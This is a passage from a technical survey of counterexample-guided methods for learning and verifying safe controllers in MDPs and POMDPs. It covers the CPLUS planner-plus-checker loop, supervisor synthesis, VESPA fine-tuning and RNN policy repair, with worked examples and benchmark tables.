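where the sum runs over the next states that are not bad. If every run eventually ends in a bad state or a harmless final one, z(s) cannot be higher than the true failure probability from s. For the Slow policy, z(Narrow) = 0.016 is a valid certificate, since 0.016 ≤ 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.016 = 0.01624. This one inequality proves that the policy violates the limit of 0.015. The states with positive values, together with the bad states, form a critical subsystem, so a certificate with as many zeros as possible yields a minimal one.

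### Critical states and critical decisions

Carr and colleagues use a simpler form of evidence that refers directly to the policy's choices. They call a state critical if the failure probability from that state exceeds a threshold λ′, which the designer can set separately for each state. A critical decision is a pair of an observation z and an action a for which

- the policy picks a with positive probability after observing z, and
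- in at least one state with observation z, the action a can lead to a critical state.

Computing these pairs takes almost no extra computation. The checker has already calculated the failure probability from every state, so a single pass over the transitions finds all critical decisions.

Critical decisions help diagnose a policy, but they do not by themselves prove that it fails. Carr and colleagues note that even a policy that meets its requirement can have critical states, depending on the choice of λ′. The definition also does not depend on how probable a transition is. In the narrow passage, both Fast and Slow are critical decisions if λ′ is below 1 for Crash, because both can lead there. Fast is ten times as likely to do so on a single attempt, but a learner needs the transition probabilities as well as the list of critical decisions to tell which action to prefer.

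### What a learner can do with each form

| Evidence | Cost | Main use for a learner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of paths | Grows with the number of paths | Shows the histories that lead to failure | Can be huge or infinite |
| Critical subsystem | NP-complete if minimal, less with heuristics | Shows where to change the policy and rules out similar policies | Lists no individual histories |
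| Critical decisions | One pass over the checker's results | Names the choices to reconsider | Does not prove failure |
| Farkas certificate | Available from the check | Lets others confirm the refutation quickly | Gives little direct advice |

A learner that queries a planner for the action to take after a given history needs counterexamples that contain paths, because a set of states does not include histories. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore have the checker return a set of failing paths, and search them for a point where the controller and the planner disagree. A learner that trains a neural network on simulated runs has less need for complete paths. It can start new simulations from critical states, or from the states of a critical subsystem, to collect more data where the policy is weak.

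A critical subsystem is especially useful to a learner that searches through tables of controllers, because it depends only on the actions and next nodes that the FSC picks in the subsystem's states. Every FSC with the same table entries for those states contains the same subsystem and also fails. If a critical subsystem in the grid example depends on only three of the 12 table entries, one counterexample rules out 16⁹ (about 69 billion) of the 16¹² four-node controllers.

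Partial observability makes all these forms of counterexample harder to use. If the learner changes the action for node n and observation z, the action changes in every state that produces z while the controller is in n. A repair that removes one failure may therefore cause another elsewhere, so the checker has to analyse the whole induced chain again.

Counterexamples can take other forms in other settings. If the environment is uncertain, the counterexample can be an environment in which the policy fails. In a continuous state space, it can be a region of states found by tracing back in time from a failure, or a set of points where a proposed certificate violates its conditions.

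### Why a missed goal is harder to prove

A path that ends in a bad state is complete evidence of a failure, since nothing that happens later can undo it. A finite path can't provide the same evidence when the requirement is to reach a good state, as in P(◇Good) ≥ λ. A robot that has stood in a corner for a thousand steps may still reach its goal later.

In a system without probabilities, the usual counterexample is a finite path followed by a loop that repeats forever. In a Markov chain, a loop is not enough, because the system may leave it. The robot that always picks Slow can remain in Narrow for any number of steps, but it eventually leaves with probability 1. To prove failure, a path has to enter a trap, a set of states that contains no good state and that the system cannot leave.

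Han and colleagues therefore first search the chain for such traps and then treat them as bad states, so that the shortest-path method works as before. Suppose the robot has to reach Goal with probability at least 0.99. Under the Slow policy, it does so with probability 0.6/0.61, or about 0.984. Crash is a trap, and the first two paths into it have a total probability of 0.0139. This exceeds the permitted 0.01, so the two paths refute the policy, provided there is also a proof that the trap has no way out. This is obvious for Crash, but a trap may contain thousands of states, and the checker has to examine all of them.

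Subsystems have a similar limitation. Deleting states can make a goal less likely to be reached, so a low probability of reaching it in a subsystem does not show that the probability is low in the full chain. The counterexample must instead be a subsystem in which the traps are too likely to be reached.

With infinitely many states, there may be no trap. For example, a robot on an endless line might move away from its goal with probability 0.6 at each step and towards it with probability 0.4. If it starts one step away, it has a 1/3 probability of never reaching the goal. But it can still reach the goal from every position, so no finite path proves that it has failed.

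## Learning a controller by asking a planner for actions

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, Counterexample-guided Policy Learning Using Sampling (CPLUS), combines the online planner DESPOT with the model checker Storm. CPLUS queries DESPOT for the action to take after selected histories, builds a finite-state controller (FSC) from the results, and checks it with Storm. If the FSC fails the check, CPLUS searches the failing paths for a history after which DESPOT would have returned a different action, and uses that history to enlarge the FSC.

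The planner is the action oracle in this loop. A poor action from it can slow the loop or prevent success, but it cannot make an unsafe controller pass verification.

### The observation table

CPLUS is a variant of L\* that keeps the planner's answers in an observation table, with rows and columns labeled by sequences of observations. The entry in row s and column e lists the actions the planner takes while observing e after it has observed s, one for each observation in e.

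A history contains both actions and observations, but the row and column labels can omit the actions because the planner's earlier answers determine them. In the grid example, g stands for a gray cell. If the planner chooses right after each of the first two gray cells, then the entry in row gg and column g is the planner's next action after the history "gray, right, gray, right, gray".

The table starts with one main row, labeled with the empty sequence ε, and one column per observation. Each main row has an extension row for every observation that could follow its sequence. The extension rows later determine how the controller moves between its memory nodes.

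Some histories cannot occur. For example, the grid robot always starts on a gray cell, so no run begins with blue. CPLUS detects these histories by searching the POMDP's transition graph and enters the symbol x ("don't care") for them without calling the planner.

DESPOT relies on random samples, so two calls with the same history may return different actions. CPLUS therefore caches every action and reuses it. Caching also saves time, because a longer history needs new calls only for the part not yet cached. However, DESPOT may still return different actions for two different histories that lead to the same belief, and these accidental differences can give the controller more nodes than it needs.

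### From the table to a candidate

CPLUS can build a controller once the table is closed, which means that every extension row has the same entries as some main row. If an extension row matches none of them, CPLUS turns it into a new main row, adds its extensions and fills them in with further queries. A closed table gives an FSC as follows:

- Each main row is a memory node, and row ε is the starting node.
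- In node s, after observation z, the controller takes the action in row s and column z.
- It then moves to the main row that has the same entries as the extension row sz.

The planner has answered only a finite number of queries, but the controller can act after any history. It treats histories alike if they lead to the same main row, and this generalisation may be wrong.

In the grid example, the planner returns "right" on both the first and second gray cells, so extension row g matches main row ε. Leaving aside rows that contain only x, the table is closed and gives a controller with one node, which always goes right.

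Storm now checks this controller for α = 0.7, so the failure probability must stay below 0.3. Three successful moves take the robot to the last column, and a fourth takes it out of the grid, which counts as a failure. This path alone has probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, which is enough to refute the controller. The controller's total failure probability is 1, because the robot repeats every unsuccessful move until it leaves the grid. With α = 0.3, the counterexample would need two paths, the second with one unsuccessful move.

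### Turning a bad path into a new column

CPLUS compares the controller's actions with the planner's along the failing paths. In the grid, both go right on the first three gray cells. On the fourth, the controller goes right again, but the planner goes up.

The wrong action comes from treating two different histories as the same, and CPLUS has to find out which two. It uses a technique that Rivest and Schapire developed for L\*. Let z₁ … zₘ be the observations up to the disagreement. For each i from 0 to m − 1, let sᵢ be the label of the node that the controller is in after the first i observations. CPLUS replaces these i observations with sᵢ and queries the planner for its final action after

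sᵢ zᵢ₊₁ … zₘ.

For i = 0, the history is the original one, so the answer is the planner's action. For i = m − 1, the answer is the controller's action, which is already in the table. The answer must therefore change somewhere between these two values, and a binary search finds the change after about log₂ m steps. If it changes between i and i + 1, the histories sᵢzᵢ₊₁ and sᵢ₊₁ lead to different actions when followed by the remaining observations zᵢ₊₂ … zₘ, although the controller treats them as the same. CPLUS adds those remaining observations as a new column, which separates the two rows.

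For the grid, the observations are gggg. The controller has only one node, so every sᵢ is ε. With i = 0, the planner's final action after gggg is "up". With i = 1, the sequence shrinks to ggg and the final action changes to "right", so the new column is ggg. In this column, row ε contains "right, right, right" and row g contains "right, right, up".

Row g no longer matches row ε and becomes a main row. Closing the table adds two more. The columns for gray cells then look like this:

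| Main row | Column g | Column ggg |
|---|---|---|
| ε | → | → → → |
| g | → | → → ↑ |
| gg | → | → ↑ ↑ |
| ggg | ↑ | ↑ ↑ ↑ |

This table gives the four-node controller for the grid policy described in the background section. Storm confirms that its safety probability is 0.729, and CPLUS returns the controller. One counterexample added three nodes because the new column also separated rows that were not in the table before.

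Bork and colleagues use a similar table to compress a precomputed strategy, but they add a column for every length up to that of the counterexample. They also have to check that rows with the same entries have matching extensions. CPLUS can skip this check because a row becomes a main row only if it differs from all existing ones.

### Safety as a discounted reward

DESPOT maximises expected discounted reward, so CPLUS has to translate safety into rewards. It gives a reward of −1 when the system enters a bad state and 0 at all other times. After a failure, the system moves to an extra state where nothing further happens. Without discounting, a run that fails has a total reward of −1 and a safe run has 0, so the probability of staying safe is the expected total reward plus 1.

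With a discount factor λ below 1, a failure at step t costs only λᵗ. If pₜ is the probability that the first failure happens at step t, the planner maximises

1 − Σ λᵗ pₜ,

whereas the true safety probability is 1 − Σ pₜ. The difference is Σ (1 − λᵗ) pₜ, which is never negative, so the discounted value can only overstate safety.

The experiments use DESPOT's default discount factor, λ = 0.95, so a failure at step 20 counts for 36% of its true weight, one at step 50 for 8%, and one at step 100 for 0.6%. A robot might have to choose between a bridge that collapses immediately with probability 0.05 and a corridor that always ends in a bad state after 100 steps. The discounted probability of failure is about 0.05 for the bridge and 0.006 for the corridor, so an ideal planner with this discount factor would choose the corridor, even though it always leads to failure.

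For any one policy, the error disappears as λ approaches 1. Chakraborty and colleagues use this to show that a suitable λ keeps the error below any chosen tolerance ε. However, their choice of λ depends on the policy, and no single λ works for all policies. If a robot can wait as long as it likes before stepping off a cliff, then for any λ below 1, a long enough wait brings the discounted value close to 1, even though the robot is certain to fall. The user has to set λ before knowing which policy the planner will follow. Chakraborty and colleagues describe 0.95 as a proof-of-concept choice. They did not calculate ε for their benchmarks, and they warn that tasks with longer horizons may be more sensitive to λ.

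This error affects only the planner's answers. Storm calculates the undiscounted probability of failure, so it would refute a controller that chose the corridor.

CPLUS adds a deadline to goals, so that a finite path can prove that the robot has missed its goal. "Reach the goal within k steps" is therefore a safety requirement and has the same kind of counterexample. A controller that passes this check also meets the threshold without a deadline, though one that fails might still reach the goal later.

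### Why a safe planner must disagree with a counterexample

The refinement step needs a point where the planner and the controller disagree. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that one exists whenever the planner's policy meets the threshold.

Let R be the checker's counterexample, a finite set of paths to bad states with a total probability of at least 1 − α. Suppose a policy σ would choose the same actions as the controller along every path in R. The probability of a path s₀a₀s₁a₁ … sₖ is

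P(s₀, a₀, s₁) · P(s₁, a₁, s₂) · … · P(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, sₖ),

which depends on the policy only through its actions. Every path in R therefore has the same probability under σ as under the controller. It follows that σ fails with probability at least 1 − α, and stays safe with probability at most α. So σ does not meet the threshold either. Conversely, a policy that does meet the threshold must choose a different action somewhere on at least one path in R.

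In the grid, any policy that goes right in all four gray cells fails with probability at least 0.6561. A planner whose policy is safe with probability above 0.7 must therefore take a different action in at least one of them. The argument requires a finite R, which may not exist if the failure probability is exactly 1 − α.

CPLUS is sound because it returns a controller only after Storm has proved that P(□¬Bad) > α. Its soundness does not depend on the planner, the discount factor or how the table generalises.

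Relative completeness does depend on the planner. Assume that its answers follow some FSC with m nodes and that this FSC meets the threshold. CPLUS then returns a safe controller after finitely many rounds:

1. A row's entries depend only on the FSC's current node and on which future histories are possible. The second of these depends on the set of states the system might be in, and there are at most 2^|S| such sets. The table can therefore have at most m · 2^|S| different rows.
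2. If a candidate fails, the planner disagrees with it somewhere on the counterexample.
3. The Rivest-Schapire step turns the disagreement into a column that separates two rows, and closing the table then adds at least one main row.
4. The number of main rows cannot grow forever, so only finitely many candidates can fail.

The bound in step 1 is far too large to predict running times, and CPLUS often stops long before it has reproduced the planner's policy, because it can stop at any safe candidate. Stopping there is also an advantage over black-box checking, where a learned model that passes the check may still differ from the real system.

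### When the method fails or runs forever

If the planner's policy is unsafe, it may agree with the controller on every path of the counterexample. CPLUS then has nothing to learn from and reports failure. This does not show that the task is impossible, since another planner might have led to a safe controller.

An unsafe planner can also lead to a safe controller by accident. Suppose that in the narrow passage the planner picks Slow three times and then Fast, which slightly exceeds the crash limit of 0.02. CPLUS can close its first table after three Slow answers, without ever querying the planner about the fourth attempt. It then proposes the controller that always picks Slow, which passes.

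The loop may run forever if the planner's policy needs unlimited memory. Each counterexample then adds nodes, but no FSC reproduces the policy, and no candidate is guaranteed to be safe. A safe FSC still exists if the planner's policy meets the threshold, but CPLUS may never find it using the planner's answers. Because the general problem is undecidable, no method can avoid all such cases. A deadline removes this difficulty because only finitely many histories matter before it. An FSC can store an action for each, although it may need a huge number of nodes.

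DESPOT's answers may not follow a small FSC, even when a simple policy would solve the task. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a version of CPLUS that takes its answers from a policy that Storm computes and uses DESPOT only for beliefs that Storm has not explored. In one card game, this version reduced the controller from 337 nodes to 31 and the time from 545 seconds to 8. Both controllers met the same threshold, so most of the 337 nodes were unnecessary.

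### An earlier method that learned which actions to permit

*Supervisor Synthesis of POMDP based on Automata Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2017) had already applied L\* to POMDPs, but to learn a supervisor, which forbids some actions after each history and leaves the choice among the rest open. The supervisor is an automaton that reads observation-action pairs and accepts the sequences it permits. The requirements have a fixed time horizon, such as "fail within three steps with probability at most 0.28", so only finitely many histories matter, which makes the problem decidable.

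Before learning starts, the method computes σ_min, the policy with the lowest failure probability. If that probability exceeds the limit, no supervisor can meet the limit. Otherwise, σ_min is already safe, and the method uses L\* to try to permit as much additional behaviour as possible.

A membership query tests whether one sequence of observations and actions would exceed the limit by itself. If it would not, the supervisor provisionally permits it. Several permitted sequences may still exceed the limit together, so a later counterexample can reverse the answer to a query. In the original L\*, answers never change. *Permissive Supervisor Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes through Learning* (2017) uses the same kind of provisional answer for MDPs.

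Each proposed supervisor then has to pass three tests. It must permit everything that σ_min does, and it must leave at least one action available in every situation that can arise within the horizon. Even the worst policy it permits must stay within the limit. If that policy exceeds the limit, the method forbids the policy's most probable failing sequence, unless σ_min includes that sequence.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this on a hand-made POMDP with five states, three actions and two observations. In the third round, the supervisor still permitted a policy that failed with probability 0.919. The method then forbade one sequence in each of three rounds. After the sixth round, the worst permitted policy failed with probability 0.271, below the limit of 0.28.

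The method terminates because the number of sequences is finite and a forbidden sequence never becomes permitted again. In the worst case it ends with σ_min alone. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. The example's six observation-action pairs give 216 sequences of length 3 and about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ of length 20. The method may also forbid harmless sequences, since it is not clear which of several sequences caused a failure.

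CPLUS requests a single action for each history instead of a set of permitted actions, which makes the check much easier. A supervisor that leaves choices open does not induce a Markov chain, so the checker has to find the worst policy under partial observation, which is itself a POMDP problem. Zhang and colleagues propose solving it with a version of POMCP, a planner that estimates values from simulated runs. These estimates converge only in probability, so passing a check based on them does not prove that the supervisor satisfies the specification. CPLUS avoids this problem because its FSCs induce Markov chains.

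CPLUS also starts without a known safe policy and can handle requirements with no time limit. The tradeoff is that its loop is not guaranteed to end.

### Results against PAYNT and Storm

Chakraborty and colleagues compared a Python prototype of CPLUS with PAYNT, which searches directly for small FSCs, and with Storm's solver, which explores beliefs. Each tool had 600 seconds per task. CPLUS and PAYNT had to reach a given threshold, while Storm reported the best probability it could achieve.

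Some of the benchmarks are card games that require a lot of memory. In the simplest kind, one card is missing from a deck, and the player draws cards at random until ready to guess which one. With three cards, the player can remember the first card and keep drawing until a different one appears, which means the third is missing. Larger decks require the player to remember every card seen so far. In another kind, the deck contains one card twice, and the player must track how often each card has appeared. In the versions below, the player must guess within 2N draws or guesses for a deck of N cards.

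The table shows 10 of the 15 main benchmarks, with times in seconds. A round is one candidate and its check, and a dash means the tool found no suitable controller.

| Task | α | CPLUS: nodes | Rounds | Time | PAYNT: nodes | Time | Storm: probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hallway | 0.99 | 25 | 3 | 78 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| hallway-2 | 0.99 | 20 | 4 | 69 | – | – | 1.00 | 0.01 |
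| hallway-simple-50 | 0.99 | 53 | 2 | 139 | – | – | 1.00 | 1 |
| cards-removed-4 | 0.5 | 48 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 2 |
| cards-removed-5 | 0.5 | 118 | 2 | 45 | – | – | 0.85 | 8 |
| cards-added-4 | 0.5 | 356 | 9 | 225 | – | – | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| cards-added-5 | 0.5 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.51 | 93 |
| cheese-maze | 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 232 |
| refuel | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 289 |
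| rocks | 0.5 | 12 | 2 | 33 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 7 |

CPLUS solved 14 of the 15 benchmarks and PAYNT solved 10. PAYNT was faster on all 10, usually more than a hundred times faster, and its controllers never had more than five nodes. CPLUS is useful when a deterministic controller needs more memory than PAYNT can search through.

The clearest case is hallway-simple-50, where the robot must go right 50 times and then down. The task has four observations, so even with only two actions, there would be 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to fill in the tables of a 50-node controller. PAYNT timed out, even though it rules out many controllers at once. CPLUS found a 53-node controller in two rounds and 139 seconds, because the planner's answers led it directly to a controller that counts moves.

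Storm solved the same task in one second, and it exceeded the threshold on all 15 benchmarks. Its policies for the hallway tasks are randomised, which can save memory because a robot that keeps trying different moves may eventually reach the target without counting. CPLUS had a harder version of these tasks, with a deadline of 100 steps and a deterministic controller. Storm's policies can also be very large. For refuel, Storm explored 26 million beliefs, while CPLUS needed only a three-node controller.

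CPLUS did better than PAYNT and Storm on a few of the additional card games. One of these games has three different cards plus a duplicate of one of them. It has no fixed deadline, but at each step the player has a 5% chance of being forced to guess. For α = 0.5, CPLUS found a 12-node controller in 9 seconds, PAYNT found none, and Storm took 183 seconds to reach a probability of 0.64.

The results were quite different on randomly generated grids, where ten per cent of the cells were holes and the robot could not tell the safe cells apart. Chakraborty and colleagues generated five grids of each size and tested thresholds of α = 0.2 and α = 0.5. CPLUS solved all 20 grids at α = 0.2. At α = 0.5, it solved all five 5 × 5 grids, two 10 × 10 grids, one 15 × 15 grid and none of the 20 × 20 grids. PAYNT solved every grid at both thresholds, except for one 20 × 20 grid at α = 0.5. It always needed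 just one node and about a hundredth of a second or less.

Small safe controllers therefore existed for nearly all of these grids, but CPLUS did not find them using the planner's answers. The discount factor may be part of the reason, since DESPOT gives little weight to late falls and the robot has to stay safe forever. Storm did even worse, reporting a safety probability of 0 on every grid. Its solver stops exploring at some point and cannot guarantee safety beyond it, and a robot that has to stay safe forever will eventually reach that point.

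### How much the counterexamples contributed

In all 28 successful runs on the random grids, the first candidate passed the check. The first candidate also passed on six of the 14 main benchmarks that CPLUS solved, and on nearly all of the additional card games. CPLUS processes a counterexample only after a candidate fails, so it processed none in these cases.

The first candidate can already be fairly complex (14 nodes for cheese-maze), because closing the table adds nodes without any counterexample. These successes show that a planner's answers can produce a good controller and that Storm can then verify it, but they are not evidence that counterexamples are a good guide when the first candidate fails.

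The main evidence for that is the eight remaining benchmarks, which took two to nine rounds. In hallway-simple-50, one counterexample was enough, much as in the grid example. In cards-added-4, CPLUS processed eight counterexamples and ended with 356 nodes. With Storm's policy as the action oracle, it needed 19 rounds but only 108 nodes. More rounds do not necessarily mean a larger controller, since closing the table can add many nodes in one round.

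Chakraborty and colleagues did not compare CPLUS with a version that refines the table in some other way, such as by testing the controller against the planner on random histories. It is therefore unclear how much faster the checker's counterexamples make the search. If the planner's policy is safe, every counterexample must contain a disagreement between the controller and the planner, whereas random tests might take a very long time to reveal one in a rare situation.

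The number of observations limits CPLUS more than the number of nodes does. Every main row needs one extension row per observation, and the table starts with one column per observation. The first table for the grid has four rows and three columns, or 12 entries. The first table for the evade-n17 model, which has 158,000 observations, would have about 25 billion entries. Most of these might be x, but CPLUS would still have to determine which histories are possible. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest symbolic automata learning as a remedy, which can treat whole groups of observations as one.

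## Retraining a policy on its own failures

CPLUS uses a counterexample to enlarge its controller and leaves the planner that answers its queries unchanged. If the policy is a neural network or a decision tree, the learner usually retrains it on the counterexample. The effect of retraining is harder to predict because the policy's parameters influence its actions in many states at once. An update that removes one failure may cause another in a state where the policy was safe before.

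The counterexample can change where training runs start, which examples the policy imitates, how its gradient is calculated, or which reward function the learner infers from demonstrations.

### Start states

Rare failures are hard to remove by training because the policy seldom encounters them. One VIPER tree failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so only about one episode in eight million would start in such a state. König and colleagues train for at most 1.1 million steps on CartPole, enough for only 5,500 full-length episodes. Their method, VESPA, therefore starts half of its training runs in regions its verifier has linked to a failure.

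By default, VESPA's verifier represents the reachable states as boxes. Cutting a box along the tree's thresholds is exact, but moving it forward by one step usually makes it too large. Suppose a position x and a velocity v both lie between 0 and 1, so the possible states form a square, and each step adds v to x. After one step the square becomes a parallelogram of area 1, but the smallest box around it has area 2. After another step the box has area 3, while the states that can actually occur still have area 1.

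Zonotopes avoid this problem. A zonotope is a symmetric set of the form {c + Gξ}, where c is its centre, G is a matrix and every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1. Parallelograms are zonotopes, for example. A linear step turns one zonotope exactly into another, but a threshold can cut a zonotope into pieces that are not zonotopes, so the verifier has to enclose each piece in a larger zonotope. König and colleagues use boxes for CartPole, where the trees often switch actions. They use zonotopes for MountainCarContinuous, where a car has to swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb the hill, and its position and velocity are closely linked.

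Training from a reachable set that violates the safety requirement would be pointless, because the failure has already happened. VESPA records the actions that led to each set, so it can reverse them one by one from the violating part to get a region of earlier states. On CartPole it goes back 10 steps, which König and colleagues chose after trying 2, 6, 10 and 14. On MountainCarContinuous it goes back all 200 steps, because a mistake at the beginning may be why the car misses its goal.

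Let D₀ be the usual distribution of initial states and B the set of regions found this way. Training runs then start from the mixture

D_mix = (1 − p) · D₀ + (p / |B|) · Σ U(b),

where the sum runs over all regions b in B, and U(b) is the uniform distribution over b. With p = 0.5, half of the runs start as usual, which helps prevent the tree from forgetting what it has already learned. The regions share the other half equally, whatever their size. If there are five regions, each gets 10% of the runs, even if the policy would normally reach it once in a million. PPO then fine-tunes the tree. Each run ends at the verification horizon, so a run that starts at step 60 of 200 lasts at most 140 steps.

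Fine-tuning may also make the tree worse elsewhere. VESPA therefore verifies every new tree and discards it if it does worse than the current one. On CartPole, the new tree must be provably safe for at least as many steps. On MountainCarContinuous, it must provably reach the goal from a larger share of the starting states. This rule prevents a decline in the overall result, but a new tree can still fail from starting states where its predecessor succeeded, as long as it gains more than it loses.

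König and colleagues measured the effect of the counterexamples by running the same loop with p = 0. This baseline uses the same verifier and acceptance rule, but all its training runs start from the usual initial states. The table shows means over 48 runs per method for CartPole and 60 for MountainCarContinuous.

| | Before | VESPA | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
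| CartPole: runs that ended for lack of memory | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| CartPole: return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar: starting regions proved | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MountainCar: policies proved completely | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar: return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, the counterexamples mainly save time. VESPA reached a mean of 85.1 safe steps after two rounds of fine-tuning, while the baseline needed ten rounds to reach that level. After three rounds, VESPA was ahead in 26 of the 48 pairs of runs and behind in 5. Later comparisons are less informative because more runs reach the memory limit, which leaves their true number of safe steps unknown. No CartPole tree was proved safe for all 200 steps.

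Much of the improvement does not depend on the counterexamples, though. On CartPole, the baseline gained at least 21 steps, compared with at least 29 for VESPA. On MountainCarContinuous, it verified nearly as many starting regions as VESPA. Repeated fine-tuning with a verifier that rejects bad results is effective on its own, and better start states make it faster.

VESPA lost considerable return on CartPole, 73 points compared with the baseline's 19. König and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning episodes end at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. But the baseline's episodes also end at step 200, so starting so many runs close to a failure probably also contributes to the loss.

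Some of the CartPole counterexamples are also spurious. König and colleagues divided the initial states behind a reported violation into 16 smaller boxes and verified each box separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes remained safe beyond the step at which the violation was originally reported. Training from the reported regions still helped, perhaps because they lie close to real failures. Spurious counterexamples were rare on MountainCarContinuous, where 98.6% of the unproved regions contained a real run that missed the goal.

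### Training examples

The loop that Carr and colleagues published in 2019 trains a recurrent network by imitation. It first computes a policy that meets the requirement in the underlying MDP, where the controller can see the state. It then runs this policy from many states and records the observations and actions. The network learns to predict the actions from the observations alone, and the model checker tests a controller extracted from the network.

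If the controller fails, the method looks for critical decisions, the choices that can lead to states with a high probability of failure. It then improves the policy at each observation z where such a decision occurs. Let p\*(s′) be the probability that the current policy succeeds from state s′. A linear program chooses the action probabilities σ(a | z) as follows:

```
maximise    the smallest p_s among all states s with O(s) = z
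subject to  p_s = Σₐ σ(a | z) · Σ P(s, a, s′) · p*(s′)
```

Suppose two states look alike. Going left succeeds with probability 0.9 from the first and 0.2 from the second, while going right succeeds with probability 0.3 and 0.8, respectively. A controller that always goes left has a 0.2 chance of success in the worse case. The linear program's solution is to go left with probability 5/12, which gives a 0.55 chance of success from both states.

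This improvement is only local. The values p\* come from the old policy, so they may become wrong once the policy changes at any observation. When one observation still requires different actions in different states, the method generates new runs from the critical states and retrains the network on those runs.

The retrained network can fail in new places, so Carr and colleagues check each new controller from scratch. They stop after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the checked probability hardly improves. On a navigation task with a 6 × 6 grid, the number of critical states fell as the probability of success rose, so new failures did not cancel out the repairs there.

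In the main experiments, the loop always ran for 10 rounds. On a 4 × 4 navigation grid, it reached a success probability of 0.82 without memory. With four memory nodes, it reached 0.92 in 59 seconds. PRISM-POMDP, a solver that approximates the space of beliefs, reached 0.93 in 1,035 seconds but ran out of memory on the 5 × 5 grid. On a 30 × 30 grid with four million states, the loop reached 0.95 after seven hours. For grids of this size, Carr and colleagues trained the network on data from a 10 × 10 grid.

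The fully informed policy provides poor training examples when the controller needs to gather information. In the RockSample benchmark, a robot can check a rock before deciding what to do with it. A policy that sees the full state never needs to check, so the training examples did not include this action. On the largest instance, the loop's controller earned a reward of 20.32. A conventional solver earned 21.64 but took more than 20 times as long.

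Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, replaced the hand-designed memory of the 2019 controllers with memory extracted from the network, using the compression method of Koul and colleagues. A failed check can then have two causes: the network may need more training, or the extracted controller may have too few memory nodes to reproduce what the network has learned. To decide between them, the method calculates the entropy of the controller's action probabilities μ,

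H(μ) = −Σ μ(a) · log μ(a),

where the base of the logarithm is the number of actions. The entropy is 0 if the controller always picks the same action and 1 if it picks all actions equally often. The method averages this value over all critical combinations of a state and a memory node. If the average is above a threshold, the controller is choosing more or less arbitrarily where it matters most, so the network gets more training examples that start in the critical states. If the average is below the threshold, the method extracts a controller with more memory nodes. (One passage in the 2020 paper gives this rule the wrong way round, but the formal definition and the worked example are clear.)

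In the worked example, three states look blue to the controller, which has to reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its entropy is 0, so the method adds a node. The new controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement. The entropy test can mislead, because entropy may also be low when the network gives high probability to a wrong action, which more memory would not correct.

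Extracted memory made a large difference on bigger problems. In a maze where lower costs are better, the new controller had an expected cost of 23 with five nodes, while the 2019 version had a cost of 100 with eleven. On a 25 × 25 grid, the new method reduced the cost from 531 to 35 but took ten times as long. Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2% of the optimum, which is roughly true of the smallest models. On a medium-sized maze, however, the cost was 13.29, about 10% above the 12.04 that a conventional solver achieved.

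The retraining examples in the 2020 version still come from a fully informed policy, so starting them in critical states does not teach the network to gather information. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, improved the examples in a different respect. They added an automaton that tracks progress on the task, and then computed the fully informed policy. Tracking progress is necessary when, for example, a robot has to travel back and forth between A and B, because the right move depends on which one it visited last. Controllers trained on the resulting examples were more likely to satisfy the requirement. Lexpop, by Hudák and colleagues, does not need a fully informed teacher, because PPO trains the network in the POMDP itself.

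### Gradients and penalties

Failures can also influence training without a model or a verifier. *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) proposes a method that searches for failures in a simulator and then adjusts the policy's gradient to remove them.

The search varies parameters such as the initial state, the mass of a cart or the length of a pole. A function f measures how well a run with parameters p meets the safety requirement, and it is negative if the run fails. Bayesian optimisation tries to find the lowest values of f in as few runs as possible. Based on the runs so far, it estimates f for untested parameters and calculates how uncertain each estimate is. It then tests the parameters with the highest expected improvement,

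E[max(0, f\* − f(p))],

where f\* is the lowest value found so far. Once it has found a failure, it excludes the surrounding parameters so that it can discover others. In searches of 200 runs, this method found an average of 174 failures in a trained cart-pole policy and between 40 and 80 in policies for three other tasks.

The repair has three steps:

1. In each failing run, find the first state where the policy violates the requirement.
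2. Train a separate policy π_c from the states before that point, with a penalty for violations.
3. Use PPO to move the original policy towards π_c's actions in these runs.

PPO normally compares the new policy with its predecessor through the ratio r of the probabilities that they give to an action. It maximises

E[min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)],

where the advantage A measures how much better the action was than expected, and clip keeps r within the given range. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta instead compare the policy π they are repairing with π_c, so that r = π(a | s) / π_c(a | s), and they set A to 1. The objective then simplifies to E[min(r, 1 + ε)]. It rewards the policy for making π_c's actions more probable, until they are 1 + ε times as probable as under π_c.

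Clipping no longer limits how far one update can move the policy, because the ratio does not include the old policy. The change stays small mainly because the update is short (20,000 to 80,000 training steps) and uses only corrected versions of the failing runs.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta compared this update with three policies they trained from scratch. The table gives the number of failures the search found.

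| Task | Original policy | Penalty during normal training | Failing runs only | Normal and failing runs | Targeted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 174 | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 80 | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
| Bipedal walker | 41 | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 41 | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

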